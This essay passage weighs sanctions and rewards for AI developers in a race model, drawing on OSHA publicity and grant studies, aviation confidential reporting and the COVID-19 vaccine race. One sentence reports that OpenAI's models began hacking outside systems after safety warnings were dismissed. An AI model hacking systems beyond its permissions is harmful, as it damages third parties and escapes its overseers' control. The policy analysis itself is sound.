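In the race model, precautions slow developers down a lot, so a sanction does harm when the risk of disaster is low. If skipping precautions made a developer only 5% faster, the innovation zone would end at a disaster probability of about 4.8%, and a sanction would suppress little worthwhile risk-taking. Many workplace precautions, such as a guard on a saw, may slow work down this little. It is much less clear whether AI safety work does too, and an inspector of a new technology may not know which precautions to look for.

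Bad publicity may improve safety compliance more than inspections do. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a certain amount. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared workplaces near employers whose penalties were just above that amount with workplaces near employers just below it. A single press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 additional inspections would have.

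Johnson's result suggests that reporting misconduct to the media, one of the sanctions Han and colleagues have in mind, can have a large effect for very little effort. In the race model, this kind of sanction can over-regulate. But the press releases Johnson studied named employers who had broken known safety rules. With an untested technology, a journalist or rival might report something harmless as dangerous, and the developer could lose the race before anyone corrected the mistake.

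Publicity may also have less effect on AI companies. On the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu notes that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion in new funding at the time. Bad publicity probably does more harm to an employer competing for local workers than to a developer whose investors hope for a prize worth trillions.

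The evidence for rewarding workplace safety is weaker. Ohio's public insurer for workplace injuries pays part of the cost when employers buy safer equipment. Wurzelbacher and colleagues (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Insurer-Supported Safety and Health Engineering Controls*, studied 468 employers who received this money between 2003 and 2009. Injury claims fell by 66% among the workers affected by the new equipment.

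This is a far larger drop than the 9.4% from inspections, but the two figures aren't comparable. The Ohio study covers only workers whose jobs the equipment changed, while the California study covers whole workplaces. Ohio employers also chose where to spend the money and probably started where injuries had been unusually common. Some of those injury rates would have fallen anyway.

The grants are harder to divert from safety than many proposed AI subsidies. An employer can't easily turn a machine for lifting heavy loads into something dangerous, but a developer can switch subsidized computing power from safety to capabilities. The closest equivalent to the grants for AI might be paying for specific testing equipment or an outside audit.

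OSHA also rewards employers for a good overall record, with less success. Workplaces in its Voluntary Protection Programs get public recognition and no longer receive routine inspections. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed 30 participating workplaces where workers had died. It found that some had stayed in the program even though serious safety failings had contributed to the deaths. Exempting safe companies from inspection costs OSHA little, but it removes the agency's means of checking whether they are still safe.

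### Lower penalties for reporting danger

In aviation, regulators use leniency to learn about dangers before they cause accidents. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license. The offer excludes crimes and accidents, and the pilot must not have broken the rules in the previous five years.

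Denmark tried a similar approach in 2001, when it required air traffic controllers to report incidents but kept the reports confidential and largely exempted those who made them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, an international group that promoted sharing safety data. The number of incidents can't have risen that much in a year, so most must previously have gone unreported.

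This is the most relevant case for a technology whose risk is unknown. Sanctions give developers a reason to hide lapses, so a regulator that relies on sanctions may underestimate the risk. If developers can report near misses without punishment, the regulator gets better evidence about which zone the race is in. SB 53 fines large developers that don't report serious incidents, but it doesn't promise leniency to those that do.

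The aviation figures show that people report more when they have less to fear, but not how many accidents this prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control were improving at the same time. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to want others to learn from a near miss, and their reports seldom help a competitor, whereas an AI laboratory's report could reveal how advanced its research is. Removing names would protect a pilot among thousands, but it might not disguise one of a handful of laboratories. Confidential warnings like those Ding suggests would avoid part of this problem.

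Leniency for self-reporting also has to exclude deliberate violations, as it does in aviation. Otherwise, a developer could skip precautions on purpose, win the race and then report itself to reduce the penalty, so the policy would reward unsafe conduct. An AI regulator would find this exclusion harder to apply when nobody has agreed on what the precautions are.

### Prizes and vaccines

Han and colleagues cite two works by Burrell and Kelly in support of rewards. The first, *Public Rewards and Innovation Policy* (2014), draws lessons from eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century Britain, when Parliament sometimes paid inventors. Its best-known offer, made in 1714, was up to £20,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude to within half a degree. Parliament also paid Edward Jenner £10,000 in 1802 and £20,000 in 1807 for developing smallpox vaccination.

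Parliament paid for safety in the sense that both inventions saved lives, but it rewarded what the inventions did, not any precautions Jenner or the clockmakers took while developing them. A developer who invents a safer car by testing it recklessly on public roads would qualify for the same kind of prize.

Parliament generally paid for inventions after people had tested them, which suggests one way to deal with unknown risk. John Harrison's sea clock had to keep time on a voyage to the West Indies, and by 1802 many doctors had tried Jenner's vaccine. A government could pay AI developers for safety only after years without a disaster. It would then not have to guess the risk in advance, but the payment would have to be large compared with the prize for winning the race, and developers would have to believe that a later government would pay it.

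The second work, *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the Challenge for Innovation Policy* (2020), appeared while companies were racing to develop the first vaccines. Han and colleagues treat that race as a case of unknown risk, where rewards are the safer choice. But in the same discussion they list medical products among the technologies that might need strong sanctions.

In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of their COVID-19 vaccine, but only if regulators authorized it. It also paid several other companies to start manufacturing before their trials were over. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have lost the money and thrown the doses away. Paying for early manufacturing saved months without shortening the trials, and is probably the closest real example of a reward that speeds up safe developers.

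The safety requirements, however, came from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which wanted large trials and asked companies to follow at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose. In September 2020 the heads of nine vaccine companies publicly promised not to seek approval until their final trials had shown that the vaccines were safe and effective. They gave up little by promising this, because the FDA would have insisted on it anyway.

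A federal declaration in early 2020 also shielded the makers of Covid-19 vaccines and treatments from most lawsuits in the United States, except in cases of willful misconduct. This weakened their reasons for caution less than a similar shield would in AI, because regulators had to examine the trial results before anyone could sell a vaccine to the public.

The vaccine race therefore suggests that rewards for speed can be safe when developers must prove they took precautions before collecting the prize. It is poor evidence for using rewards instead of sanctions. Regulators could demand that proof because they already knew how to test vaccines, even though a new one could still have unknown side effects. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether an advanced AI system will cause a disaster.

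Russia showed what the vaccine race might have looked like if final trials had not been required. It approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, after trials on only 76 people and before the final trial had begun. Russia could announce that it had won, but the European Medicines Agency never approved the vaccine, which kept it out of most of the EU. Pfizer and its competitors had much more to lose from skipping final trials, since they expected to earn most of their money in countries that required them.
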